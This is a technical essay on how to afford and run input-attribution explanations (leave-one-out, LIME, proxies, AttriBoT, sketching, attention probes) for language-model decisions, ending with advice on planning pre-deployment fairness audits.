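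Taking fewer samples is the cheapest remedy, but it makes the explanation less reliable. AWS's own example for text uses only 100 samples, which is half the number of words in a 200-word ticket. Google Cloud offers a different way to estimate Shapley values, in which the customer sets the number of random orders for adding the features, from 1 to 50. Each order takes roughly one prediction per feature, so for 200 features the lowest setting takes about as many predictions as LOO and the highest about fifty times as many.

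### An inequality for checking affordability

Suppose that a company will spend at most *b* dollars on each decision, including its explanation. If it has a fixed daily budget, *b* is that budget divided by the number of decisions. An input of *N* tokens in *n* units, with *c* tokens of instructions and *m* output tokens per call, is affordable if

$$p_{\text{in}}\,[\,nN + c(n+1)\,] + p_{\text{out}}\,m(n+1) \le b$$

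where $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are the prices of one input token and one output token. The bracket is the token count from the previous section. If the provider caches the instructions, *c* should be multiplied by the cache discount (0.025 for Fable 5.2). If the auditor repeats every call to average out noise, the whole left-hand side should be multiplied by the number of repeats.

The system must also stay within the provider's limits in its busiest minute. If *D* decisions arrive in that minute, and the provider allows *R* calls and *T* input tokens per minute, then

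$$D(n+1) \le R \quad\text{and}\quad D\,[\,nN + c(n+1)\,] \le T$$

The next table shows the longest input that a company can afford to explain word by word, calculated from the first inequality. The assumptions are the same as for the ticket system: one token per word, 100 tokens of instructions, a one-token answer and no discounts.

| Limit per decision | Frontier model ($8/$40) | Cheap model ($0.10/$0.50) |
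|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | 9 words | 267 words |
| 10 cents | 70 words | 948 words |
| $1 | 304 words | 3,110 words |

Price cuts have a limited effect on these thresholds. For long inputs, the cost grows with the square of the length, so halving the price lets the company explain inputs only about 40% longer. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the model's price as a fifth lower than its predecessor's. That reduction lengthens the longest affordable input by no more than 12% when the text is much longer than the instructions.

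Shortening the input has a much larger effect. If the company routed 100,000 chat messages of 20 words a day instead of 200-word tickets, explaining all of them would cost $2,084 a day on the frontier model and $26 on the cheap one. Deleting whole sentences instead of single words also helps. If each ticket has ten sentences, an explanation takes 11 calls. The daily bill falls to $2,524 or $32, and the system needs 764 calls a minute, well within every limit in the table above. A sentence may be precise enough for an employee who wants to know why a ticket arrived in the wrong queue.

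A high price per explanation is also acceptable when decisions are few and important. Explaining a 2,000-word business loan application word by word costs about $34 on the frontier model. A bank that decides 20 such applications a day would pay $674 daily, much less than the cost of one wrongly refused loan or a lawsuit over it.

Explaining every decision is easiest with small classifiers that run on the company's own hardware. A model the size of BERT-base needs no instructions, so explaining a 200-token ticket takes 40,000 tokens. For 100,000 tickets a day, that is about 9 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. One graphics processor that sustains 100 trillion operations a second would finish them in under two and a half hours. A model with 70 billion parameters would need about 65 such processors running all day to process the same number of tokens.

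A company that fails the test for its preferred model can still explain some of its decisions. If it has the model's weights, it can also use explanation methods that add only a few per cent to the time each decision takes.

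## Reducing the calls when only an API is available

An auditor without access to a model's weights can still make fewer calls to it. The easiest way is to delete larger units, but this loses detail. A coarse-to-fine search recovers much of that detail by scoring large units first and dividing only the most important ones into smaller units.

### Coarse-to-fine search

Suppose a document has 10 paragraphs of 10 sentences each. Deleting one sentence at a time takes 101 calls, including one on the full document. The auditor can instead delete one paragraph at a time, which takes 11 calls, and then delete the 20 sentences of the two highest-scoring paragraphs one at a time, for a total of 31 calls. With 20 tokens per sentence and 100 tokens of instructions per call, this reduces the total input from 210,100 tokens to 62,700.

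Deleting words only from the highest-scoring sentences saves even more calls. If the top two sentences have 20 words each, deleting those words one at a time adds 40 calls, for a total of 71. Doing the same for every word in the document would take 2,001.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues automated this search in a method called MExGen, which uses language-processing software to split a text into paragraphs, sentences, phrases and words. The auditor can exclude parts such as the system prompt. MExGen rescales the scores so that the lowest becomes −1 and the highest becomes 1, then divides the top few units whose rescaled score is above a threshold. In tests on a small summarisation model, it divided up to three sentences, each with a score at least two-thirds of the way from the lowest to the highest.

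*Believe The HiPe* (2021) introduced an earlier form of the search for image analysis, called hierarchical perturbation. The method first hides large regions of an image, then divides only the regions that score above the midpoint between the highest and lowest scores so far. The paper reports that this was about ten times faster than existing methods.

Leap, an AI interpretability company, adapted the method to language models behind an API and compares it to a binary search. If only one token in 1,024 matters, repeatedly halving the text finds it in 21 calls. But if every piece passes the threshold, halving takes 2,047 calls, about twice as many as LOO. Leap's version uses overlapping pieces, and the company estimates that it could take four or more calls per token in the worst case.

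The saving therefore depends on how much of the text matters. In the 10-paragraph document, dividing nine paragraphs takes 101 calls, the same as deleting each sentence in turn, and dividing all ten takes 111. The search is also slower than LOO when the auditor sends calls in parallel, because each round needs the results of the previous one.

A coarse search can miss sentences that matter. If one sentence raises the probability of the label by 0.3 and the next lowers it by 0.3, deleting their paragraph may barely change the probability, so the search never tests the sentences individually. It can also miss evidence that appears in two paragraphs, since the model can still use one when the other is deleted. To estimate how often the search misses something, the auditor can test the individual sentences of one randomly chosen low-scoring paragraph in each document, which takes 10 calls per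 document.

MExGen's selection rule also misses units with strongly negative scores. These scores end up close to −1, so the search doesn't divide the units. Such units pushed the model away from its answer, and Li and colleagues found them the most useful for diagnosing errors. An auditor who wants to find them can rank units by the absolute value of their scores.

### C-LIME and the faithfulness results

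MExGen can score units with LOO or with C-LIME. Ordinary LIME deletes about half of the units on average, while C-LIME deletes at most two or three at a time, which keeps the altered texts close to the original.

C-LIME doesn't save calls compared with LOO, even as part of a coarse-to-fine search. When Monteiro Paes and colleagues explained summaries from larger models, they first deleted each sentence in turn and split the top quarter into phrases. They then made as many C-LIME calls as there were phrases in the whole document. An article of 20 sentences with five phrases each would take 121 calls. Deleting each phrase in turn would take 101, and a coarse-to-fine search that uses only LOO would take 46.

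The extra calls improved faithfulness only slightly. To measure faithfulness, the researchers removed the highest-ranked text first, up to 20% of the tokens, and recorded how much the output changed. Across eight model-dataset combinations, the LOO version of MExGen scored at most about 4% lower than the C-LIME version. With Llama 3 8B on question answering, LOO scored 54.9 and C-LIME 56.4. PartitionSHAP, a version of SHAP that scores groups of tokens, scored 38.5 with at least as many calls. It beat MExGen in only one of the eight combinations.

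An auditor with a tight budget should therefore use LOO at every level. However, these comparisons don't show how much accuracy the coarse first step loses compared with deleting each phrase in turn. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel measured that loss in *AttriBoT*, but on models whose weights they had.

For models that return only text, Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested four output scores besides the similarity between the embeddings of the original and new answers. BERTScore compares the embedding of each token in one answer with that of the most similar token in the other. Two others use a second language model to estimate the probability of the original answer given the new one as input. The last uses a model that classifies whether one answer logically implies the other. The scoring models have at most 1.5 billion parameters, so the auditor can run them locally without further API calls.

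The researchers recommend using log probabilities where the API returns them. Of the methods that don't need them, BERTScore and the embedding comparison gave the rankings closest to those from log probabilities. In a survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners, 57% thought the BERTScore explanations reflected the model better and 35% preferred the log-probability ones. The survey measured only which explanations the practitioners found convincing, and they could not see what had driven the model.

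Asking the model to rank the parts of its own input takes only one call. For news summaries by Granite 3.3 8B, these rankings scored 9.5, compared with 18.9 for MExGen using LOO and log probabilities. The larger DeepSeek-V3 did better and equalled LOO on one of two datasets, with a score of 13.5. Both models are far behind the best models of 2026, so newer models may rank their inputs more accurately.

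### Running the explanation on a cheaper model

A coarse-to-fine search still sends every call to the model under audit. Another approach sends most calls to a proxy, a cheaper model whose explanations stand in for the audited model's. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this with LIME and Kernel SHAP in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, using small open models as proxies. They accepted a proxy's explanation only after two checks.

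The auditor runs the first check once for each task. It compares explanations from the proxy with explanations from the audited model on inputs where both models give the same answer. An explanation's fidelity, *q*, is the share of altered inputs for which its linear model correctly predicts the audited model's output. For each input the auditor calculates

$$d_i = q_{\text{proxy}}(x_i) - 0.9\,q_{\text{audited}}(x_i)$$

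If the audited model's own explanation is right on 92% of altered inputs and the proxy's on 86%, *d* is 0.86 − (0.9 × 0.92) = 0.032. A positive average *d* means the proxy's explanations reach at least 90% of the fidelity of the audited model's own.

After each input the auditor calculates a 95% confidence interval for the average of *d*:

$$\bar{d} \pm t\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here *n* is the number of inputs tested so far, *s*<sub>*d*</sub> is the standard deviation of the differences, and *t* comes from the t-distribution. The proxy passes if the whole interval is above zero and fails if the whole interval is below zero. If the interval includes zero, the auditor tests another input. If it still includes zero after 50 inputs, the proxy fails.

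Checking the interval after every input gives an unsuitable proxy many chances to pass by luck, so the true error rate can be higher than the 95% interval implies. In the experiments, however, an average of 98.9% of the proxies that passed did meet the standard. With LIME, the check rejected between a fifth and a quarter of the proxies that would have been good enough.

The second check applies to each input the auditor wants to explain. If the proxy and the audited model give different answers, the auditor explains the decision with the audited model instead, using the full number of calls. On high-school chemistry questions, explanations from the small model Qwen 2.5 7B correctly predicted 59% of GPT-4o's outputs. That rose to 73% when Liu and colleagues kept only the questions on which the models agreed. GPT-4o's own explanations reached 80%.

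The experiments covered 12 models and used 1,000 altered inputs per explanation. The table gives the results for LIME explanations of GPT-4o. The savings are for the best proxy on each task. The last column is the fidelity of Qwen 2.5 7B's explanations divided by the fidelity of GPT-4o's own.

| Task | Saving with a paid proxy | Saving with a local proxy | Relative fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 90% | 93% | 98% |
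| Multiple-choice questions | 79% | 82% | 92% |
| Short written answers | 92% | 96% | 92% |

Liu and colleagues report an average saving of 90.5% for GPT-4o. That figure matches their results for local proxies, which they count as free, so it excludes the cost of the auditor's hardware. An earlier preprint of the same work, *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), gave 88.2%. The savings are smaller when the audited model is already cheap. For GPT-4o mini, the best paid proxies saved 68% on film reviews and 65% on multiple-choice questions.

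Disagreement between the models limits how much a proxy can save. Suppose GPT-6 Luna stood in for Claude Fable 5.2 in the ticket system, at one-eightieth of the price, and the two disagreed on 10% of tickets. The daily cost of the explanations would fall from $48,640 to about $5,400. About $4,860 of that would pay for explaining those tickets with Fable, so a cheaper proxy would save little more.

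The first check needs full explanations from the audited model. Fifty explanations with 1,000 altered inputs each take 50,000 calls, which Liu and colleagues price at more than $100 for GPT-4o. With LOO on 200-word tickets, the same number of explanations would take 10,050 calls. An auditor can reuse the audited model's outputs to test several proxies.

A proxy can reach over 90% relative fidelity without finding the right words 90% of the time. If the audited model labels 85% of the altered reviews positive, a rule that always predicts "positive" is right 85% of the time without identifying any important words. An auditor who wants to use a proxy's word rankings should compare them directly with LOO rankings from the audited model during the first check.

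The expensive models in the experiments were also older ones (GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 and large versions of Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1), and small proxies may resemble the 2026 frontier models less closely. Liu and colleagues expect the match to weaken on tasks that need complex reasoning. The auditor would then have to query the audited model more often and would save less.

### Using a proxy to choose the passages

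Proxy explanations can fail completely on long documents. In *Focus-LIME*, Liu and colleagues found that LIME scored 0 on full contracts and scientific papers. Explanations from a proxy, with 10,000 altered inputs each, also scored 0. Since LIME failed on both models, the cause may be the length of the documents rather than the proxy.

The proxy was still good at finding the relevant passages. LIME used the proxy's outputs to score paragraphs and then the sentences in the best ones, in a coarse-to-fine search. A final round of LIME then used the audited model's outputs and altered only the words in the chosen passages. On contracts, this scored 0.481 for GPT-4o, almost the same as the 0.489 when GPT-4o also chose the passages. Because the final ranking is based on the audited model's outputs, a bad proxy can cause an important passage to be missed but can't give a word a false score.

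Liu and colleagues tested this approach only with LIME, but it would also suit LOO. If a local proxy narrows a 2,000-word document to five sentences of 20 words, scoring those words on the audited model takes 101 calls instead of 2,001. Two more calls can check this selection. The answer should stay the same when only the selected sentences remain, and change when they are deleted.

### Training a model to produce explanations

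Rezaee and colleagues go further and train an explainer that makes no calls to the audited model once it is ready. They collect 20,000 prompts with the audited model's answers and use them to train two small networks. The first learns to score how well a prompt and an answer fit together by comparing real pairs with mismatched ones. The second, the explainer, learns to select the few prompt sentences that best fit any given sentence in an answer. Training took about 30 hours on two graphics processors.

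The prompts in their tests averaged about 15 sentences, and LIME used 1,000 calls on each prompt. The trained explainer's training data takes 20,000 calls, so it uses fewer calls than LIME after 20 prompts. LOO needs only 16 calls for a 15-sentence prompt, one for the original answer and one for each deleted sentence, so the trained explainer uses fewer calls than LOO only after about 1,250 prompts. If the company has already stored the original answers, LOO needs 15 calls per prompt and that number rises to about 1,330.

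Some companies can train an explainer without extra calls because their logs already contain the training data. A system that writes 100,000 replies a day produces 20,000 examples in about five hours.

Logs contain only answers to complete prompts, though, so an explainer trained on them learns which prompt sentences and answer sentences tend to occur together, but not what happens when a prompt sentence is missing. Rezaee and colleagues can also include answers to shortened prompts during training, but this requires more calls. They found it unnecessary on standard benchmarks but useful at larger scale.

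The faithfulness test used short biographies that models wrote from lists of facts. The model wrote one new biography from only the facts the explainer had selected for a sentence, and another from only the remaining facts. The score is how much more strongly the first biography implied that sentence than the second did, so a higher score means a better selection. For Llama 3.1 8B, the trained explainer scored 0.108, sentence-level LOO with log probabilities 0.123, LIME using only text 0.131, and random selection −0.244.

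The trained explainer loses little on this measure, but its results depend heavily on which measure is used. When the researchers used embeddings to compare the meaning of sentences, the explainer scored 0.023 and LIME scored 0.301. Matching the text of the facts to that of the biography scored 0.240 and required no calls or training.

Asking Gemini 2.5 Flash to rate the importance of each fact also did slightly better than the trained explainer, scoring 0.120 on the first measure. If that takes one call per prompt, the trained explainer would need 20,000 prompts to break even on the number of calls.

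The next table compares how many calls each method makes to the audited model for 15-sentence prompts split into three paragraphs of five sentences. It excludes the calls that produced the original answers. The counts are for a coarse-to-fine search that divides one paragraph, a proxy that disagrees with the audited model on 10% of prompts, and a first proxy check that uses 50 prompts.

| Method | 1,000 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
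|---|---|---|
| LOO by sentence | 15,000 | 150,000 |
| Coarse-to-fine LOO | 8,000 | 80,000 |
| Proxy with both checks | 2,250 | 15,750 |
| Trained explainer | 20,000 | 20,000 |

Under these assumptions, the trained explainer needs fewer calls than the proxy only beyond about 12,800 prompts. The explainer is also specific to one task and one model, so a company that changes models has to collect new answers and train again. Training will rarely be worthwhile for a pre-deployment audit of a few hundred or a few thousand inputs.

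### Whether a proxy's explanation is audit evidence

An audit is about one particular model, but a proxy's explanation describes a different one. Two models can reject the same applicant for different reasons: the proxy might do so because of a short work history, and the audited model because of the name of a school. The proxy's explanation would still pass the agreement check, because both models rejected the applicant. The task-level check would probably pass too if the school affected only a few applications, since it tests an average.

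Finding rare and unexpected faults like this is a main reason for doing an audit. Liu and colleagues themselves warn in *Focus-LIME* that relying entirely on a proxy can produce unfaithful explanations.

An explanation that looks right to people isn't necessarily faithful to the model either. Picov and Goru (2026), in *RoPE-LIME*, call the closed model once, then use a small open model to measure how the probability of that answer changes as they remove parts of the prompt. They don't check whether the two models behave alike. On 50 multiple-choice questions, their method matched the words that people had marked as influential with an F1 score, a standard measure of agreement, of 0.51, compared with 0.37 for a method that queried GPT-4o mini for every altered prompt. But if GPT-4o mini relied on words that people would consider irrelevant, a faithful explanation would score badly on this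 test.

An auditor can instead use the proxy's explanation to choose which words to test on the audited model. Testing the three words the proxy ranks highest in a 200-word application takes four calls, one on the full text and one with each word deleted. For 1,000 applications, that is 4,000 calls instead of the 201,000 needed for full LOO explanations. The results are the audited model's LOO scores for those three words, so they are as good as the scores a full LOO explanation would give for them.

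Confirming leads in this way can't show that something has no effect on the audited model. The model may still depend on school names even if the proxy gives them a low score. An auditor who wants to report that school names have no effect should query the audited model on every application in the sample with and without the school name, which takes two calls per application.

The auditor should choose the proxy, and do so before seeing any of its explanations. Monteiro Paes and colleagues warn that a developer could hide undesirable behaviour by choosing which altered inputs to test. They suggest that a separate party compute the explanations and be allowed many queries. A developer who chooses the proxy could hide behaviour in a similar way, because several proxies may pass the checks and the developer can report the one whose explanations look least concerning.

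## Reducing the cost when the model's weights are available

Each call in an LOO explanation processes almost the same text as the one before. An API customer gets at most a discount on the repeated text, but someone who runs the model on their own hardware can avoid much of the repeated computation. They can also use the gradients and attention patterns that an API doesn't return. A company that deploys an open-weight model already has this access, but an outside auditor of a closed model has it only if the owner agrees.

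### Reusing work between deletions

In each layer of a language model, every token has a key, which affects how strongly other tokens draw on it, and a value, which carries the information they receive from it. In a model that processes text only from left to right, a token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it. Deleting the 50th sentence of a document therefore leaves the keys and values of the first 49 sentences unchanged.

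In *AttriBoT*, Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024) store the keys and values from the full text and reuse them for the units before each deletion. When unit *i* is deleted from a text of *n* units, the model processes only the *n* − *i* units after it. In theory, this halves the total work across all deletions, from *n*(*n* − 1) units to *n*(*n* − 1)/2. In practice, LOO ran about 1.6 times as fast. At that speed, explaining 100,000 tickets a day with a 70-billion-parameter model would take about 41 graphics processors instead of 65. The scores stay the same apart from small rounding differences, and Liu and colleagues recommend always using this technique.

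The technique doesn't work for models such as BERT, which read in both directions, because a deletion changes the keys and values of earlier tokens too. It also saves less when long instructions follow the document, since the model must reprocess the instructions for every deletion.

### Grouping and proxies in AttriBoT

Liu and colleagues save more computation by accepting approximate scores. They use a coarse-to-fine search and a proxy model, as an auditor with only API access can, but with changes that reduce the computation further.

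After scoring whole paragraphs, their search discards the low-scoring ones and scores the remaining sentences in the shortened text. For a document with ten paragraphs of ten sentences, keeping two paragraphs means ten passes over 90 sentences each, then 20 passes over 19 sentences each. The model processes 1,280 sentences instead of 9,900. However, the final scores apply to a two-paragraph document that the model never received in service. A sentence that mattered only in combination with a discarded paragraph can get the wrong score.

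The search relies on a paragraph's score being close to the sum of its sentences' scores. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that often require facts from several paragraphs, the two had a correlation of 0.97 for Llama 3.1 70B.

Like the small model in *RoPE-LIME*, the proxy in AttriBoT scores the audited model's answer instead of writing its own, so the two models don't have to give the same answer. The proxy's scores had a correlation of 0.94 with the 70B model's when the proxy had 8 billion parameters, and 0.88 when it had 1 billion.

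These correlations make the proxies look more reliable than they are. Liu and colleagues also tested whether a proxy could select sentences for the 70B model to rescore. They used an outlier test to find the sentences with unusually large scores on the 70B model. The 8B proxy's top ten sentences missed 15% of them, even though the documents averaged only 41 sentences.

The table gives the number of arithmetic operations for each method, assuming about two operations per parameter per token. The audited model has *P* parameters, the proxy has *P*′, and the text has *n* units of *T* tokens each. Grouping puts *H* units in each group and keeps a fraction *β* of the groups. Proxy selection keeps a fraction *α* of the units for the audited model to score again. The example uses a 100-sentence document with 20 tokens per sentence, a 70B audited model and an 8B proxy, with *H* = 10, *β* = 0.2 and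 *α* = 0.1.

| Method | Operations | Example | Speed-up in theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact LOO | 2*PTn*(*n* − 1) | 2.8 × 10¹⁶ | 1 |
| Reusing keys and values | *PTn*(*n* − 1) | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ | 2 |
| Grouping | 2*PTn*[(*β*² + 1/*H*)*n* − *β* − 1] | 3.6 × 10¹⁵ | 7.7 |
| Proxy only | 2*P*′*Tn*(*n* − 1) | 3.2 × 10¹⁵ | 8.8 |
| Proxy selection | 2*PTn*[(*α*² + *P*′/*P*)*n* − *α* − *P*′/*P*] | 3.4 × 10¹⁵ | 8.1 |

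Proxy selection takes only slightly more computation than using the proxy alone, because the 70B model scores just ten sentences. It gives the auditor scores from the audited model itself for the sentences most likely to matter.

The savings multiply when the methods are compatible. In this example, grouping, using an 8B proxy and reusing keys and values together cut the computation by a factor of more than 100. In the experiments, the fastest combinations ran more than 300 times as fast as exact LOO.

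Liu and colleagues report that computing an explanation can then be 30 times faster than generating the answer. The 70B model took 18 GPU-seconds to answer an average HotpotQA question, so an explanation at that speed would take about 0.6 GPU-seconds. The advantage would be smaller for a classifier, which has no long answer to generate. Exact LOO on a 41-sentence document takes 41 extra passes. A 300-fold reduction would bring that down to about a seventh of the computation in one pass, little enough that a company could still explain every decision.

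The 300-fold speed-up reduced accuracy on HotpotQA by 10%. Accuracy was measured by mean average precision, which is high when the important sentences rank near the top, and the important sentences were those that human annotators had marked as evidence. An auditor cares more about agreement with the audited model's exact LOO scores. Liu and colleagues found that their approximations were closer to the human annotations than to those scores, so the 10% figure probably understates the loss for an audit.

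Smaller models from the same family as the target model were somewhat more accurate proxies than models from a different family, such as Mistral 7B for Llama 70B. But a company that has fine-tuned its own 70B model may not have a small version trained on the same data.

### Sketching: estimating all the scores from random directions

AttriBoT offers no guarantee about the size of its errors. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (November 2026), Liaw, Mehta and colleagues prove such a guarantee for a different method, if the model meets a condition called stability.

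The method treats deletion as a matter of degree. Each token *i* has a deletion weight $w_i$, which is 0 if the token is fully present and 1 if it is deleted. At 0.5, every attention head halves the token's attention weight before normalizing. Let $\phi(w)$ be the output score for deletion weights $w$. The full text has the score $\phi(0)$, and the text without token *i* has the score $\phi(e_i)$, where $e_i$ is 1 for token *i* and 0 for every other token. Setting a token's deletion weight to 1 differs slightly from cutting it out of the text, because the remaining tokens keep their original positions.

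A Taylor series expresses the effect of a full deletion in terms of the model's behaviour near the full text:

$$\phi(e_i) = \phi(0) + T^{(1)}_i + T^{(2)}_{ii} + T^{(3)}_{iii} + \dots$$

The first-order term $T^{(1)}_i$ is the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as token *i*'s weight starts to decrease. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, provides this term for every token at once. The first-order term would be enough if the output changed in proportion to the token's weight, and the later terms correct for deviations from that proportionality.

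Computing those corrections directly is expensive. The second-order coefficients form a table $A$ with $n^2$ entries, though LOO needs only the *n* entries on its diagonal. Liaw and colleagues estimate the diagonal without computing the table. They choose a random complex number $g_j$ for each token and measure how the gradient changes when all the weights move in the direction $g$. This gives the product $Ag$ for about the cost of a few gradient calculations. Multiplying its *i*th entry by the complex conjugate of $g_i$ gives

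$$(Ag)_i\,\overline{g_i} = A_{ii}\,|g_i|^2 + \sum_{j \neq i} A_{ij}\,g_j\,\overline{g_i}$$

On average $|g_i|^2$ is 1 and the sum on the right is 0, so the result is a noisy estimate of $A_{ii}$. One random direction gives such an estimate for every token. The same calculation also estimates the third-order and higher terms.

The algorithm repeats this for many random directions, removes the most extreme results, and averages the rest. It also estimates how noisy each token's result is. For each of the noisiest tokens, it gets the exact score by running the model with that token deleted.

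Stability limits the size of the higher-order terms. Liaw and colleagues take the condition from Gunn (2026), in *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, which predicts how a model would behave without part of its training data. The condition is

$$\|T^{(r)}\|_F \le \frac{\alpha(B)}{B^r}$$

for every $B > 0$ and every order $r \ge 1$. The left side is the square root of the sum of the squares of all the coefficients of order *r*. The value of $\alpha(B)$ must not grow with the length of the text. Setting $B = 4$, for example, makes the limit four times smaller at each successive order.

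The limit applies to all the tokens together, so only a certain number of them can have large higher-order terms, however long the text is. The algorithm handles those tokens with exact deletions. To estimate every LOO score to within an error proportional to ε, with a fixed probability of success such as 99%, it needs a number of calls of order

$$\min\left(n,\ \frac{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

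Once the text is long enough, the number of calls no longer depends on its length. Adapting Gunn's method directly would take on the order of $\log(n)/\varepsilon^2$ calls, ignoring smaller factors. Applying the random directions to the gradient instead of the output needs fewer calls because it reduces the noise.

Only someone with the model's weights can run this algorithm, because an API doesn't return gradients or accept a word that is half present or has a complex weight. It accepts only text with the word present or absent.

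### What the lower bound means for an API auditor

Liaw and colleagues also prove that, for some stable functions, any algorithm that learns about the model only through calls needs a number of calls of the same order as the formula above. This holds even if each call returns the output, the gradient and all higher derivatives for any choice of weights.

This lower bound also applies to an auditor whose calls return only the output. The richer calls return that output too, so any method that could estimate the scores of every stable function from outputs alone, with fewer calls than the bound, would also work with the richer calls, which the proof rules out. The bound doesn't cover methods that study the model's weights directly.

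The two bounds show how the number of calls grows, but they don't provide a usable budget. With $\alpha(4)$ set to 1, an error of 0.01 and a 99% chance of success, the constants in the proof give more than 110,000 calls. Ordinary LOO would need fewer calls for any shorter text, and each of its calls takes less computation than a sketching call. For the same error, the constants in the lower bound give a minimum of less than one call. An auditor can still use the growth rate, since halving the error takes slightly more than twice as many calls.

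Constants in proofs are often much larger than an algorithm needs in practice, but Liaw and colleagues' experiment is too small to show whether that is true here. They ran Llama-3.2-1B on one prompt, which contained 12 short news items and a question about the colour of a heated ceramic coating. They scored whole items instead of tokens and used eight random directions per trial. Their estimates varied less than those from Gunn's approach with the same number of directions. They call the experiments "extremely minimal" and note that deleting each of the 12 items in turn may be faster.

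The evidence for stability is also limited. Liaw and colleagues found that the estimated size of the coefficients fell over the four orders they measured, but they always kept the item containing the answer in the prompt, so their measurements leave out the deletion that changed the output most. Gunn tested the condition in a minimal set of experiments on microgpt, a tiny language model. An auditor also needs to know $\alpha(4)$ to turn the guarantee into a margin of error, and neither study measures it for a large model. For now AttriBoT is the more practical choice, even though it has no guarantee.

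### Training a probe on LOO scores

A company can also run LOO once and use the results to train an explainer that needs little compute. The explainer can be very simple if it uses the attention weights that the model already computes for each decision.

Attention weights show how strongly the model draws on each earlier token, but a simple average of them is an unreliable explanation because many attention heads have patterns that have little to do with which text affects the output. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) learn how much to rely on each head. They ran 32 trials on each of 2,000 training examples, deleting a random half of the text in each trial and recording how the probability of the model's answer changed. They then fitted one coefficient per head to predict those changes. Training took about 64,000 passes through the model, but explaining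 a new answer took less than half as long as one pass. The explanations were about as faithful as those from methods that make at least 32 passes for every answer.

*Jevidence* (Cheng, Geuter and colleagues, November 2026) applied this idea to "System One" models. These classifiers are built from language models and return a probability for each answer option without writing any text first. A ticket router could work this way.

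To train the explainer, Cheng and colleagues split each training document into units, mostly sentences and table rows. They computed the LOO score of every unit. They also recorded the attention that each unit received from the last position in the prompt, where the model makes its decision, and from the few positions just before it. The explainer is a linear probe, meaning a weighted sum of these numbers:

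$$s_j = \sum_{h=1}^{H}\left(\theta_h\,a_{jh} + \theta_{H+h}\,\bar{a}_{jh}\right)$$

Here $a_{jh}$ is the attention that unit *j* receives in head *h* from the last position, and $\bar{a}_{jh}$ is the average it receives from the preceding positions. Training sets the weights $\theta$ to maximize the correlation between the scores $s_j$ and the LOO scores of the units in the same document. The eight main models needed only 256 to 768 weights each.

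Cheng and colleagues scored variants of the probe by how often the top-ranked unit was one human annotators had marked as evidence. Using LOO deletions for training instead of random ones raised the average from 56.0% to 63.1%. Replacing attention from the last position with attention from the preceding positions raised it to 83.5%.

The probe added 2% to 7% to the median time per decision on 3,279 test questions from seven datasets. LOO took 33 to 36 times as long as a decision with the probe. The ratio was higher for average time, at 40 to 49, because long documents have more units to delete.

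Training requires a full set of LOO scores but no human labels. The training set had 44,747 questions and 379,405 units, so computing the scores took about 424,000 passes for each model. LOO by sentence on 100,000 ten-sentence tickets a day takes a million extra passes. If the passes cost about the same, the company would recover the cost of training in about ten hours of traffic.

Work on images suggests a similar scale. In *Learn to Rank* (2026), a trained explainer for an image classifier had saved as much time as its training took after about 1,000 to 19,000 explanations, depending on which slower method it replaced. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) also fits one weight per attention head in a model that reasons about pictures, using 32 random deletions per training example.

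This weakens the distinction that Zhang and colleagues draw between always-on explanations and work done before deployment. LOO may take too much compute to run on every decision, but a company can run it offline and use the scores to train a probe that takes little enough compute to run on every decision. The company would still have to train a new probe whenever it changed the model.

### Validating the probe

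The probe needs its own validation, because the published tests don't show how well it explains a model's decisions. Cheng and colleagues wanted to find text relevant to the question, whether or not the model used it. The probe did this better than the LOO scores it was trained on. For one model, Jeff-1.1-Large, the probe's top-ranked unit was human-marked evidence 90.3% of the time, compared with 78.4% for LOO, partly because LOO does badly when evidence is duplicated.

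Some of this advantage is a flaw in an audit, because an auditor would want to know when no passage had affected the decision. Cheng and colleagues identified a group of questions that the model could answer without the document. On those questions, the probe's first choice still matched the human annotations at least 20 percentage points more often than LOO's did. Like a proxy, the probe could also hide a screening model's reliance on a school's name by highlighting the work history instead.

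The probe can also be sensitive to its settings. For a model based on Qwen 27B, the probe's top choice on questions about financial reports matched the annotations 69.3% of the time when it used eight preceding positions and 93.5% when it used seven. A company that tested the probe only on other kinds of documents would have missed the problem.

A better test compares the probe with new LOO scores from the same model, on inputs like those it receives in service. Cheng and colleagues used such a measure to choose the number of preceding positions:

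$$q = \frac{\max(0,\ \text{LOO score of the probe's top unit})}{\text{largest LOO score in the document}}$$

If the largest LOO score in a ticket is 0.40 and the sentence the probe ranks first has an LOO score of 0.30, *q* is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. The reported average of *q* includes only questions where the largest score was at least 0.05. The company should check inputs below that threshold separately, because the probe ranks a unit first even when none of them matters.

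The probe's scores can't identify those cases. Training rewards correlation within each document, so the scores show which units matter more than others but not how far the probability would fall. To check a given decision, the system can delete the probe's top unit, run the model once more and show the explanation only if the probability falls noticeably. This roughly doubles the computation for each decision, whereas full LOO on a ten-sentence ticket would multiply it by eleven.

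## Planning an audit before deployment

An audit before launch avoids the main constraints on live explanations, because the company can wait for the results and decide how many inputs to explain. The auditor first decides what question the audit should answer, then chooses the units and output score, then the cases and edits. The auditor then sets the number of model calls, runs a pilot, sets a pass mark and writes a report that states how uncertain the results are.

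### Fixing the question

An auditor who already suspects a particular word rarely needs LOO. To find out whether an applicant's name affects a screening model, the auditor can swap the name and compare the two outputs. This takes two calls per application, however long it is, whereas running LOO on every word of a 200-word application takes 201. For 200 applications, the totals are 400 and 40,200 calls. Testing ten suspected words one at a time against the same original takes 11 calls per application. If the model writes free text, the auditor has to repeat each call, as in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*.

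Direct tests can be large and still cost little. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compared 24,024 pairs of fictitious candidates who differed only in name, using 6,006 real job postings. At one call per candidate, this takes 48,048 calls, about as many as LOO needs for 239 applications of 200 words. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) changed the race and sex of patients in medical cases. They sent 3,120 requests to each model they reached through an API, and the most expensive model cost $6.81. They used several names for each group because an effect found with a single name might come from something else about that name.

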